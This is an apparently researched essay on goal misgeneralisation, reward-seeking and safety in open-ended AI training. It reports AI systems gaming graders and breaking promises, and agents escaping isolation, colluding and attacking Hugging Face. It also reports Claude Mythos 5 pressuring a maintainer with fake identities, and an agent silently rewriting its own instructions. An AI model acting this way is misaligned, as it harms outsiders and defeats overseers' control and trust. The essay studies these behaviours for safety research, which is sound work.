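ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation here because its estimate of regret was misleading. An agent rarely opens all three chests by luck. Suppose it has never opened more than one on a level and now opens one every time. Its best and average scores are both 1, so its estimated regret is 0. A perfect agent would open three, so the true regret is 2, ignoring the discount for time. ACCEL passed over levels like this and made the error worse by filling its store with edited copies of less useful ones.

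The percentages in the table would probably differ for another agent. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers made the dish especially conspicuous by repeating its position six times in the data the agent received. When they gave the position only once, all the methods, including domain randomisation, were fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. A developer therefore can't assume that 1% or 10% is a safe share of such levels for a robot, whose cameras may make some irrelevant feature more noticeable than the thing that matters.

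### What the remedy takes for granted

A regret-based designer can only use levels that it can produce. PLR replays levels from its random generator, and in the main experiments ACCEL's edits moved walls and the mouse's starting point but never the cheese. If the generator never placed the cheese away from the corner, neither method could expose the problem. ACCEL succeeded even in that case when its edits could also move the cheese.

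As with the rescue drone's cliffs, somebody has to make the generator able to produce the feature that would reveal the wrong goal, and it isn't always obvious what that feature is. Shah and colleagues observe that training always holds many features of the world fixed, and give the example of a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic that keeps booking restaurant tables during it. Imperfect variety can still help. In some cases, agents trained with the regret-based methods learned to find cheese anywhere in the maze, even though the cheese had only appeared in a small region around the corner during training. Agents trained with domain randomisation did badly whatever the size of the region. Wider variety may also do harm if it favours agents that pursue reward itself.

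The reward must also be correct in the levels that would reveal a wrong goal, which are often the unusual situations that designers have thought about least. If the reward omits a penalty, the omission produces no regret, so the search does not select levels that expose it. A reward that mistakenly favoured crowding a walker at a cliff edge would be worse, because the search would select cliff edges until the drone had learned to crowd people there.

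*CoinRun* (2023), another paper about the same platform game, describes an agent that trained on ordinary levels, then continued to learn on levels with the coin elsewhere, where it received no information about reward. The paper reports that the agent learned to go for the coin. This approach could be useful when developers don't trust their grader in unusual situations, but they still need to be able to produce those situations.

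Regret estimates can also fail where they matter most, because they overlook solvable levels that the agent has never solved. If a mouse always runs to the corner, the method depends on the mouse finding the cheese by accident. This happens often enough in a maze of 13 by 13 squares but would be much less likely in a city.

Mead and colleagues found that replay methods such as PLR fail in larger mazes because random generation rarely produces the levels that matter. Their alternative, DEGen, builds each level while the agent explores it, so DEGen gets feedback on each part and not just one score at the end. It did better in large mazes, but they designed it to train better maze-solvers and did not set out to test for misgeneralised goals.

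The second theorem also assumes that training gets close to the lowest possible worst-case regret. If the designer finds levels only within δ of the worst, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + δ. Monette and colleagues' method provably converges, but to a point where neither the designer nor the agent can gain much by a small change, so a much better policy may exist further away. In practice, they also drop some of the proof's conditions because the agents perform worse with those conditions.

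Hidden information weakens the guarantee further. Suppose the set of levels includes the earlier puzzle with two identical doors, where no policy can get its worst-case regret below 0.5. A policy that ignored the cheese half the time in ordinary mazes would also have a regret of 0.5 there, so improving in those mazes would not lower its worst-case regret. The guarantee for ordinary mazes becomes 0.5 + ε, which is hardly any protection. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* suggests that a refined rule could solve this by continuing to reduce regret on other levels after the worst case stops improving.

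Even the full guarantee may be too weak for a dangerous machine. With a tolerance of 0.01, a rescue drone could meet it by being slightly slow on every flight, or by flying perfectly 99 times and killing someone on the hundredth, if a death scores 0. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that theories which compare an agent with the best possible one cannot separate disappointing results from catastrophic ones. They propose comparing the agent's results with what would have happened if nobody had deployed an agent. By that standard, the mouse in the corner is useless but did no damage, since a maze without a mouse would also have scored zero. The agent that followed the wrong partner did damage, because its score fell well below zero.

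### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

The theory identifies when an agent could learn a proxy goal, but not which goal it will learn. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) try to predict the goal from the agent's training history. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in generated mazes, then trained most of them again with a different object. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, many of which included a colour or shape it had never seen, and recorded which object it reached first.

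Nothing in training had taught the agents how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, yet their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

With scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs, the model predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour.

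They also found that preferences from the first stage of training survived the second. Their explanation is that training raises the value of the current target only until it is high enough, and splits the increase among the target's features. In a simplified example, a target needs a total value of 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and the cross shape a value of 2 each. When the target changes to a red ring, red already contributes 2, so the target needs only 2 more. Red rises to 3, the ring shape gets 1, and the cross shape keeps its 2.

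If this agent meets a black cross and a black ring, the model predicts a 73% chance that it will choose the cross, even though its latest training rewarded it for reaching a ring. An agent trained only on the red ring would favour the ring. A fuller version of the model, fitted to agents trained in one stage, also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two.

These results bear on the earlier question of whether a motive such as hoarding could survive further training. A company that retrains an agent from a large simulated world to do a particular job may add a new goal without removing the old one, especially if some of the same behavior serves both goals. But Brown and Young's agents were small networks with 4.8 million parameters, the mazes were only 8 by 8 squares, and each training history was tried with only one random starting point. A preference for crosses is also much simpler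 than a drive to accumulate resources.

Agents such as SIMA 2 receive their goals in words, which could help them understand what their designers want but doesn't guarantee it. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it asked the user for the values of two unknown variables and then calculated an answer. They told it to give the answer once it knew all the values. When the sum contained no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher often still asked a question like "What's 6?" first. All ten examples had included a question, just as every maze in the mouse's training had cheese in the corner. Gopher dates from 2021 and was not trained with RL, so this is weak evidence about current agents.

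## Does training in many environments teach agents to pursue reward itself?

More varied training can expose an unintended goal such as running to a corner, but not the unintended goal of simply scoring well. Every training environment has a score, so an agent with that goal will do what is rewarded in all of them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may score the model during training, test it before release or monitor it afterwards. The definition covers both models that value approval for its own sake and models that want something else and seek approval to avoid retraining. A model can also be reward-seeking on programming tasks that resemble its training but not in ordinary conversation.

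All the measurements so far come from language models. What they imply for game and robot agents depends on how those agents work.

### How reward-seeking differs from reward hacking

Meinke (2026) complains in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that people keep confusing reward-seeking with reward hacking. Reward hacking describes what a model does, and reward-seeking describes how it decides what to do, so a model can show either, both, or neither.

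| | Does not reason about reward | Reasons about reward |
|---|---|---|
| Scores well in an unintended way | The CoastRunners boat circles the lagoon | A model realises that it can write a program that only appears to pass its tests, expects this to score higher, and does it |
| Behaves as intended | A model solves a programming task without thinking about its score | A model considers faking the test results, expects a grader to notice, and solves the task properly |

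The boat had no concept of a grader. The model in the lower right corner is the hardest to recognise, because it behaves exactly as its developers wanted. It may stop behaving well when it expects that nobody is grading it, or that it can fool the grader.

Meinke uses the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to show how this can go wrong. OpenAI's agents attacked the platform during a security test. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded them for hacking Hugging Face, so they must have worked out that the attack would help them score well.

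In a smaller example, a user asked an unreleased version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but stray data next to the request indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4.

### Why variety might favour it

If a language model trains on thousands of programming tasks, knowing how to repair a faulty calendar helps with only a few of them, but working out what the tests probably check helps with nearly all, so training repeatedly reinforces that habit. According to *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026), a well-rewarded behaviour improves with practice and strengthens the motive behind it at the expense of other motives, and both effects spread to similar tasks.

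RL training has become large and varied, and developers have good reasons to keep adding tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Reflection used RL to train a language model on software, mathematics, science, web search and office tasks. The model made more than 100 million attempts in four weeks, and its abilities were still improving as the company added computing power. The report does not say that this training made Beam a reward-seeker.

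A habit that is useful in many environments isn't necessarily a cause for concern. Arithmetic is widely useful too, as a commenter on the essay *Physics of RL* points out. Whether reward-seeking spreads depends on whether it gets more reward than the alternatives.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, from early 2026, states this argument mathematically. Its toy model divides a language model's attempts at a task into those where the language model reasons about reward and those where it relies on a local skill, meaning what it has learned about that particular task.

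The skill gap is how much higher the model scores when it reasons about reward than when it doesn't. Learnability is how quickly the model improves at each approach with practice, and it practices an approach only when it uses it. Transfer is how much practice in one environment affects the model in others. Both the habit of thinking about reward and skill at either approach can transfer.

In a single environment, reward-seeking can win by starting with an advantage that the local skill is too slow to erase, or by starting level and improving faster. With many similar environments, the equations keep the same form, but transfer makes learning faster. If skill at reward-seeking transfers much better than local skill, there is usually some number of environments above which reward-seeking wins. The essay calls this number the critical diversity.

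A simplified version shows how such a threshold can arise. The rule and all the numbers here are invented for illustration. Let p be the share of attempts on which the model reasons about reward, and N the number of environments. In each round of training,

change in ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.01 × M × p(1 − p) × skill gap,

where M = 1 + 0.1(N − 1). The expression ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds of reward-seeking, which rises as p rises. M says that each additional environment contributes a tenth as much as the first. The factor p(1 − p) is tiny when the model nearly always uses the same approach, because training then has few chances to compare the two.

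Suppose p starts at 1%, and reasoning about reward raises the average score from 0.5 to 0.9, a skill gap of 0.4. For simplicity, assume the gap stays at 0.4 for 1,000 rounds, after which the local skill closes it and p stops changing.

| Number of environments | Share of reward-seeking after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 5% |
| 300 | 91% |

The share passes 50% at about 260 environments. A developer who saw only the results for 100 and 200 environments would have little warning of the result at 300. If reward-seeking starts ten times rarer, at 0.1%, the share passes 50% at about 2,500 environments. *Physics of RL* finds a similar relationship in its fuller model, where plotting critical diversity against the starting share on logarithmic axes gives roughly a straight line. Making reward-seeking rare before RL may therefore only delay it.

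The result reverses if the skill gap is negative, as when thinking about the grader wastes time. More environments then make the model give up the habit faster.

### Assumptions that may fail

The essay also simulates environments that differ from one another, with more transfer between similar ones. More variety still increased reward-seeking, provided that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills. The argument depends mostly on these conditions, which the simulation assumes.

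Several of the toy model's other assumptions are doubtful. It treats each attempt as purely one approach or the other, lets both eventually reach a perfect score, and adds up the effects of transfer without allowing for interference between them. It also assumes that skill an agent gains without thinking about reward doesn't help when it does think about reward. That can't be quite right, since an agent that has guessed what a grader rewards still has to write the program. The essay suggests that correcting this would make reward-seeking win more easily. But a commenter notes that the toy model includes no penalty for using either approach. If reward-seeking mostly depends on task-specific skill, the extra reasoning may not be worthwhile.

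A motive also has to appear before training can strengthen it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that this is true of RL in general, because a reward function can only evaluate what the model tries. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* uses simulations to examine how small differences in the starting model can grow when RL favours whatever is already common. What a model has read about graders before RL could therefore matter as much as the number of environments it trains in.

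*Physics of RL* says not to take its details too seriously and proposes testing them on small language models in which researchers can measure skill gaps and transfer. This caution seems right, because the essay gives a reason to expect a threshold but no way yet to tell where it lies for a real model.

### Variety with a fixed amount of training

Another difficulty is that the toy model trains in every environment until progress stops, so adding environments also adds training. Any increase in reward-seeking might come from the extra training rather than the number of environments.

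Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. A trait can be any tendency whose frequency researchers can track, such as cheating or reasoning about a grader. The framework is meant to let developers address the cause of a bad trait instead of training against its symptoms. Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and tested the framework on several models and RL pipelines.

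It predicts that, with computing power held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. This is plausible because spreading a million attempts over 1,000 environments instead of 10 cuts the attempts available to develop a skill specific to one environment from 100,000 to 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere can still develop over all million attempts.

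The same reasoning applies to good general strategies, such as reading the instructions carefully. Variety should favour general strategies over narrow ones, but we can't predict from this which general strategy agents will learn.

### Measuring it by changing a model's beliefs

A model that pursues reward and one that pursues the task itself behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. Reading a model's written reasoning only partly helps distinguish them. In tests that targeted reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30–32% of attempts but chose the action the grader would reward in 39–42%.

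Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead changed what models believed about their graders and tested whether their behaviour changed to match. They trained a model on artificial articles, papers and textbook passages that presented an invented fact as true. In one case, the invented fact was that graders prefer list comprehensions, a compact way of writing repeated steps in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. They trained a second copy of the model on the reverse claim.

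It matters that the grader and the user have opposing preferences. If a model learned only that graders like list comprehensions and then wrote more of them, it might have assumed that users like them too, or reading about them in the documents might simply have made it more likely to use them. Stating the grader's preference in the instructions wouldn't work well either, because capable models suspect a test, as GPT-5.5 did in one trial before choosing the user's style.

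Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, express the result as

Grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f).

Here f is a behaviour and ¬f is its opposite. The first term is how often the model does f after learning that the grader (G) prefers f and the other party (D) prefers ¬f. The second term is how often it does f after learning that G prefers ¬f and D prefers f. A model that ignores both parties' preferences has a gap of zero, one that always does what the grader prefers has a gap of 100 percentage points, and one that always does what the other party prefers has a gap of −100.

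The team applied this method to versions of o3 saved at different stages of one RL run that aimed to improve abilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests and three harmless matters of style, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training, though the strength of this trend varied between tests. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

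The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Grader gap |
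|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could look very honest or very dishonest depending on what it believed about its grader. A developer who ran only an ordinary honesty test might learn more about those beliefs than about the model's honesty. For the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking below its usual rate, probably because so much text about honesty made the model more honest. Comparing the two copies largely cancels out this effect. A second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed a similar change.

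Højmark and colleagues tested their interpretation of the gap on models whose leanings they already knew. Redwood Research had trained two models to cheat. For the one based on gpt-oss-120b, the gap on list comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less for the one based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had taken up cheating more weakly. The team also trained three models to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model sided with the party it had learned to flatter.

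This is strong evidence that the method detects a real tendency, and good evidence that the tendency grew during o3's training. It doesn't show that the variety of environments caused the growth, because the team compared early and late versions from a single run rather than runs with few and many environments. Longer training, better reasoning and greater knowledge of how AI developers grade models could all have contributed.

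### A failed replication on Olmo 3

The theory and the measurement come from overlapping groups, since Meinke is an author of both the o3 study and *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, so outside tests are valuable. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the measurement during an AI safety course. The effect did not appear in the model tested, Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after RL.

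Olmo's RL may have been too short or too narrow to produce reward-seeking. Perhaps Olmo rarely reasoned about graders before RL, so RL had little to strengthen. Or the artificial documents may have changed Olmo's beliefs less than o3's, which would make the gap small for a reason unrelated to reward-seeking. The toy model can explain the result if Olmo was below the threshold and o3 above it. But a model with an unknown threshold can fit almost any pair of results, so this result gives it little support.

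*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* compares two versions of the model that differ only in about three extra weeks of RL. The longer-trained version's outputs mentioned about twice as often that it might be in a test. However, Olmo may have learned to notice tests without learning to try to please the grader.

The original team has published its artificial documents, so other researchers can now repeat the experiment more easily. *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates* links to them, and a reader there raises the possibility that the method works only because models have not yet learned to distrust such documents.

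### Could a game or robot agent seek reward?

The small network that steered the Delft racing drone could not be a reward-seeker in this sense, because its inputs contained no description of a grader and it had no way to form a belief about one. Researchers could not run the contrastive test on it because it could not process text.

A simulated mouse trained in a maze may learn to run to the corner because that earned points during training, but it does not run there because it expects points. Training it in more kinds of maze can't teach it to think about the grader that awards the points.

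The answer is less clear for an agent that receives its recent rewards as an input. In principle, it could learn to repeat whatever raises them, which would be a simple form of reward-seeking. The agent that followed the wrong partner around the coloured spheres had this information but kept losing points, so access to the reward isn't enough to make an agent pursue it.

SIMA 2 is a more plausible candidate because its underlying language model may have learned from its training text how developers grade AI agents. Since its automatic grader scores videos, SIMA 2 might learn that the task is to make the video look successful. A household robot trained the same way could push the mess under a sofa, where its camera can't see it. None of the measurements above tested such an agent, so this is only a possibility.

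Whether a robot could pursue reward itself depends partly on its design. A language model may plan the robot's work while a small network keeps it balanced. Only the language model could form beliefs about a grader, but the balancing network would carry out the model's plans just as competently whatever their aim.

### Does variety prevent wrong goals or create them?

This research suggests that variety can encourage reward-seeking, which is compatible with the maze experiments' finding that well-chosen variety can prevent other wrong goals. A search for high-regret levels exposes a mouse that runs to the corner. But a skilled reward-seeker scores well in every level, so its regret is close to zero and the search does not detect it.

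If the proxy goal is to please the grader, and the grader is always right, then the proxy score equals the true score on every level, so generating more levels can't distinguish the two goals. Højmark and colleagues therefore warn that the usual remedy, broader training, may fail against reward-seeking. The minimax-regret guarantee still holds wherever the agent tries to please an accurate grader. It doesn't cover an agent that believes nobody is grading it, and a generator can't produce truly ungraded training levels because it needs a score to calculate regret.

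Developers could create levels that only appear to be ungraded. A reward-seeker that was fooled would misbehave and lose points. But it might then learn that such levels are graded, and misbehave only when it has better reason to think it isn't being graded.

For a small policy such as the mouse's, variety is therefore a clear benefit, provided that the reward is correct. For an agent built on a language model, much depends on which strategies compete with reward-seeking. The toy model compares it with local skills, but doing what the developers intended is also a general strategy. With clear instructions and accurate graders, both general strategies earn the same score, and variety gives reward-seeking no obvious advantage. Reward-seeking scores higher when a grader rewards mistakes, or when the instructions are so vague that guessing the grader's criteria helps. Training on a thousand new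 tasks with careless automatic tests could therefore remove many of an agent's narrow wrong goals and still teach it to seek a high score from the grader.

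## What happens when agents act on real systems or keep learning after release?

Most of the cheating and wrong goals described so far did no damage because they were confined to games or closed tests. An agent can leave those conditions by reaching real systems, as several language-model agents did in 2026, or by continuing to learn until it no longer behaves like the agent its developers tested.

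### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents exercises in exploiting known software flaws, and about 700 of the agents ended up attacking Hugging Face. Investigators for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), traces the attack to the agents' search for ways to cheat.

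An estimated 30–40% of the exercises have no solution that follows the instructions. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but some that were given impossible exercises found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 agents eventually took part, and many worked together to fool the automatic grader. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about how the grader worked.

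Within hours of starting to talk, the agents had worked out answers that would have passed. But they believed a second check would examine how they had obtained these answers, so they didn't rely on them. They attacked a real company to get past this second check, which OpenAI wasn't running.

The agents knew that Hugging Face was not part of the exercise. METR found no agent that had concluded otherwise, and many acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human.

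The agents obtained private database records and repositories from Hugging Face and shared them with one another. They also took over a workspace that someone else was renting from a cloud company. METR did not assess the full extent of the damage. It also had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and warns that its analysis may contain errors.

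The agents' preoccupation with the grader looks like reward-seeking and supports Meinke's reading of the attack. But some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own exercise so that others could learn about the grader, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not have done. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included some collaboration, which may partly explain this.

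OpenAI had already seen a milder version of this. In late June, agents had exchanged messages through the same internal system and gained administrator access to it. OpenAI paused some tests, worked on the weakness and erased the messages. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day new agents were communicating again. The repair had not removed whatever made them look for a way to communicate.

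### Claude models in security tests

Later in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models at a security exercise in a simulated network. AISI had given the models internet access to download tools and switched off some of the developers' safety filters.

Agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of the 122 attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Claude Mythos 5, which made 43 attempts, and one to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but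 noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Nine of 43 attempts is 21%, but the attempts were not independent. Later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so 21% is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere.

AISI concludes that the agents were trying to solve the exercise. Faulty instructions sometimes led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. But the instructions can't fully explain the behavior, because in some attempts an agent had everything it needed to solve the exercise properly and still targeted outsiders.

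It is harder to establish whether Mythos 5 thought it was still in a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Results were similar for other companies' models. A model's written statement that its target isn't real is therefore weak evidence that it made an honest mistake.

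Four other incidents look more like honest mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes security exercises in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They therefore had good reason to treat the targets as part of the exercise. Anthropic notified everyone affected.

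One of these incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the model had internet access. A wider search of about 481 million found no other case of similar severity.

Accurate instructions might have prevented the incidents that Anthropic described. They would probably have had less effect on Mythos 5, which often attacked even though it could state the harm. They would probably not have changed what the OpenAI agents did, because those agents already knew that Hugging Face was off limits.

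### Could simulated training have contributed?

All these agents were language models doing security exercises, most with safety filters switched off. No robot or game-playing agent was involved, and none of the investigations identified training in generated environments as the cause. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, although OpenAI has reported that agents were using unauthorised message boards during training as early as May. Anthropic included records from RL environments in its wider search, but it checked them for contact with the internet, not for what the agents had learned.

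Simulated training could plausibly contribute to this. Suppose an agent meets a million tasks during training and testing, and only ten of them involve real systems. An agent that assumed nothing was real would be right 99.999% of the time, and it would lose no reward for the assumption unless a grader noticed the ten exceptions and penalised the harm. Almost every task would be non-distinguishing, in the terms of the maze experiments, because an agent that cares about real people would earn the same score as one that assumes there are none.

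More realistic simulators could make this worse. An agent trained in crude generated worlds can learn that a detailed scene is probably real, but it can't use that cue if the generated worlds look like photographs. This would affect agents that can reason about their situation, such as SIMA 2. The small network that steered the Delft drone can't consider whether it is in a simulation, but it also learned to fly where collisions hurt nobody.

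### How an agent can change after release

An agent can change after release without being retrained. OpenAI's agents became more effective over several days by sharing notes and tools, which requires no change to their parameters. Sheth and colleagues cite a case involving OpenClaw, the agent program that deleted a user's emails. An OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file guiding its own behaviour, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Users can also install add-ons that let the program rewrite its instructions and memory without asking the user.

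Agents that update their parameters could change much more. The general argument for concern about them is older than today's language-model agents. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that there is a basic tension between creativity and control in any search that keeps inventing. They distinguish three levels of objective:

- The ideal objective is what the designer wants, which normally includes not hurting anyone.
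- The explicit incentives are what the process rewards.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue.

In ordinary training, the explicit incentives usually reflect what the designer wants fairly directly. For example, a designer who wants a program to recognise faces rewards it for recognising faces. In open-ended search, the incentives are closer to a guess about what conditions will lead to something good. Ecoffet and colleagues use biological evolution as their example. Evolution rewards only survival and reproduction, which seem to have nothing to do with intelligence, yet it produced human beings. Humans still pursue things such as food and sex that used to serve reproduction, but they have also invented birth control.

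The mismatch between agents' incentives and their behaviour can have benefits. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that art, justice and much else that people value would disappear if everyone maximised their number of descendants. A designer who forced agents to pursue the explicit incentives exactly might therefore lose the best results of the search. But departures from the incentives aren't guaranteed to be good.

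Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies that want to develop the same technology. One lets scientists study anything and publish everything, so it makes rapid progress but may also publish the design of a weapon. The other has a central agency that decides what scientists work on and whom they may tell, which is safer but may prevent discoveries the society needs. Ecoffet and colleagues do not know which arrangement between these extremes is best.

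The evidence on whether anyone can steer such processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc and failed to solve the problem they were brought in for. Ecoffet and colleagues propose testing this directly in software by running an open-ended search for a while, making several copies, continuing each with different random numbers, and measuring how far the results diverge. If the copies ended up with similar agents, developers could predict the outcome better than the theory suggests.

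Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *Alignment Newsletter #115* that open-ended search makes the problems of deep RL harder but doesn't add different ones. This seems right for most systems in this field. POET, ACCEL and XLand generate new levels or tasks, but people decide how to score the agent. A gap between the ideal objective and the explicit incentives leads to reward hacking, and a gap between the explicit incentives and the agent's own incentives leads to goal misgeneralisation. Shah's view is less convincing for a system such as OMNI-EPIC, where a language model also writes the rewards, because the explicit incentives change during the search.

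### When a safety judgement stops applying

Sheth and colleagues express the problem mathematically. Let A_t be whatever the system produces at time t, such as the current version of a household robot's policy. M_t is an observer's ability to predict the system after studying it up to time t, and L(M_t, A_u) is the observer's error in predicting a later version, A_u. The system is novel if, for every u later than t, there is an even later time w such that

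E[L(M_t, A_w)] > E[L(M_t, A_u)],

where E is the average over chance. An observer who stops studying the robot at time t will always find that some later version is harder to predict.

To bring in safety, they write h(A_u) for the harm that version A_u does. The risk as the observer estimates it at time t is

R_t(A_u) = E[h(A_u) | M_t],

and the version counts as acceptably safe if this is no more than some threshold ε. A safety certificate fails over time if

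R_t(A_u) ≤ ε but R_t(A_w) > ε.

Suppose the threshold is one injury per million hours of use. A tester who has studied the first ten versions of the robot expects 0.5 injuries per million hours from version 11 but 3 from version 50. Approval of version 11 should therefore not cover version 50.

Both estimates in this condition come from the same observer at the same time, so it describes a danger that the tester already expects. Much of Sheth and colleagues' argument is about dangers that nobody foresees. These would need a different condition, such as

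R_t(A_w) ≤ ε but R_u(A_w) > ε.

Here the tester thinks at version 10 that version 50 will be safe, but learns by version 30 that it won't be. Repeated checks might catch this danger in time, even though a single check before release misses it.

The definition of open-endedness gives some reason to expect repeated checks to help. Besides being novel, the system has to be learnable, which in the same notation means that

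E[L(M_u, A_w)] < E[L(M_t, A_w)].

A tester who has studied the robot up to version 30 should therefore know more about version 50 than one who stopped at version 10. But learnability concerns average prediction error, so a tester could get better at predicting how the robot folds laundry without learning anything about the rare occasions when it traps someone's hand.

### Does unpredictability mean danger?

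These formulas define one way a safety judgement can fail, but they don't prove that it will. Novelty doesn't imply harm, since a program that composes ever more surprising melodies can satisfy the novelty condition forever while h stays at zero. A predictable system can also be very dangerous, such as a bulldozer that follows a fixed route through an occupied house.

A system can also be novel in this sense without becoming much less predictable. If the observer's error for successive versions is 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, the error keeps rising but never reaches 2. This satisfies the condition, even though version 1,000 is barely harder to predict than version 10.

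People can often predict what matters without predicting the details. They can't foresee every move of a strong chess program, but they can easily foresee that it will follow the rules and beat most people. Likewise, a robot arm can't push harder than its motors allow, whatever it learns. Ecoffet and colleagues also acknowledge that open-ended search may have higher-level regularities that designers could use.

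Unpredictability matters most when an agent tries many new things and some of them could do serious harm. Suppose one new behaviour in 1,000 is dangerous, and an agent tries 1,000 of them on real systems. If each is an independent draw, the chance of at least one dangerous behaviour is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

An open-ended agent acting on a real system could do harm with a single unexpected action, though it could try a million of them in a game with nothing of value in it without hurting anybody. Its unpredictability also makes dangerous behaviours harder to screen out, because testers don't know what to look for. This is a good reason to doubt claims that such an agent is safe, but it doesn't show that the agent is likely to do harm.

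Lack of foresight was also only part of the problem at OpenAI. The company had seen agents break out of their isolation less than two weeks before the tests resumed, even if nobody expected an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

### Must speed and novelty reduce safety?

Sheth and colleagues make the stronger claim that an open-ended system can't maximise speed (the rate at which it produces new things), novelty (how original those things are) and safety together. They argue that the conflict is structural and that improving any two of the three "necessarily degrades the third".

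They don't derive this from their definitions or measure it. Their main example is OpenClaw, which reportedly gained over 300,000 users within 60 days, while its public collection of add-ons grew to more than 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the collection, but showing that fast growth caused them would require a comparison with a similar project that grew slowly. The number of users also measures popularity, not how fast the system invents things.

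It is easy to defend the narrower claim that speed and novelty compete with safety when the amount of review is fixed. Suppose a company's reviewers have 40 hours a day between them. A routine change takes half an hour to check and a very original one takes two hours, so they can check 80 routine changes or 20 original ones a day. If the system produces more, some changes go out unchecked.

But the amount of review isn't fixed. If better tools halved the time each check takes, the company could release twice as many changes, or more original ones, without lowering its standard. A company that reviews carelessly could also improve safety without giving up speed or novelty. The trade-off therefore depends on how much checking a developer can do, and it becomes severe when agents improve faster than the methods for checking them.

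### The case for open-ended learning

Some researchers see open-ended search mainly as a way to make agents safer. A search that keeps producing new situations can find dangers that nobody thought to include in a fixed set of tests, and train the agent to cope with them. Earlier results support this view, since high-regret mazes made maze mice more reliable and varied opponents did the same for racing drones.

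The argument can extend to learning after release. An agent that stops learning stays the same while the world changes, so a judgement about its safety can go out of date. The scheduling assistant that keeps booking restaurant tables in a pandemic is harmless, but a delivery robot that can't adapt to a new kind of electric scooter could injure the scooter's rider. In Sheth and colleagues' notation, the harm h can rise even though A never changes.

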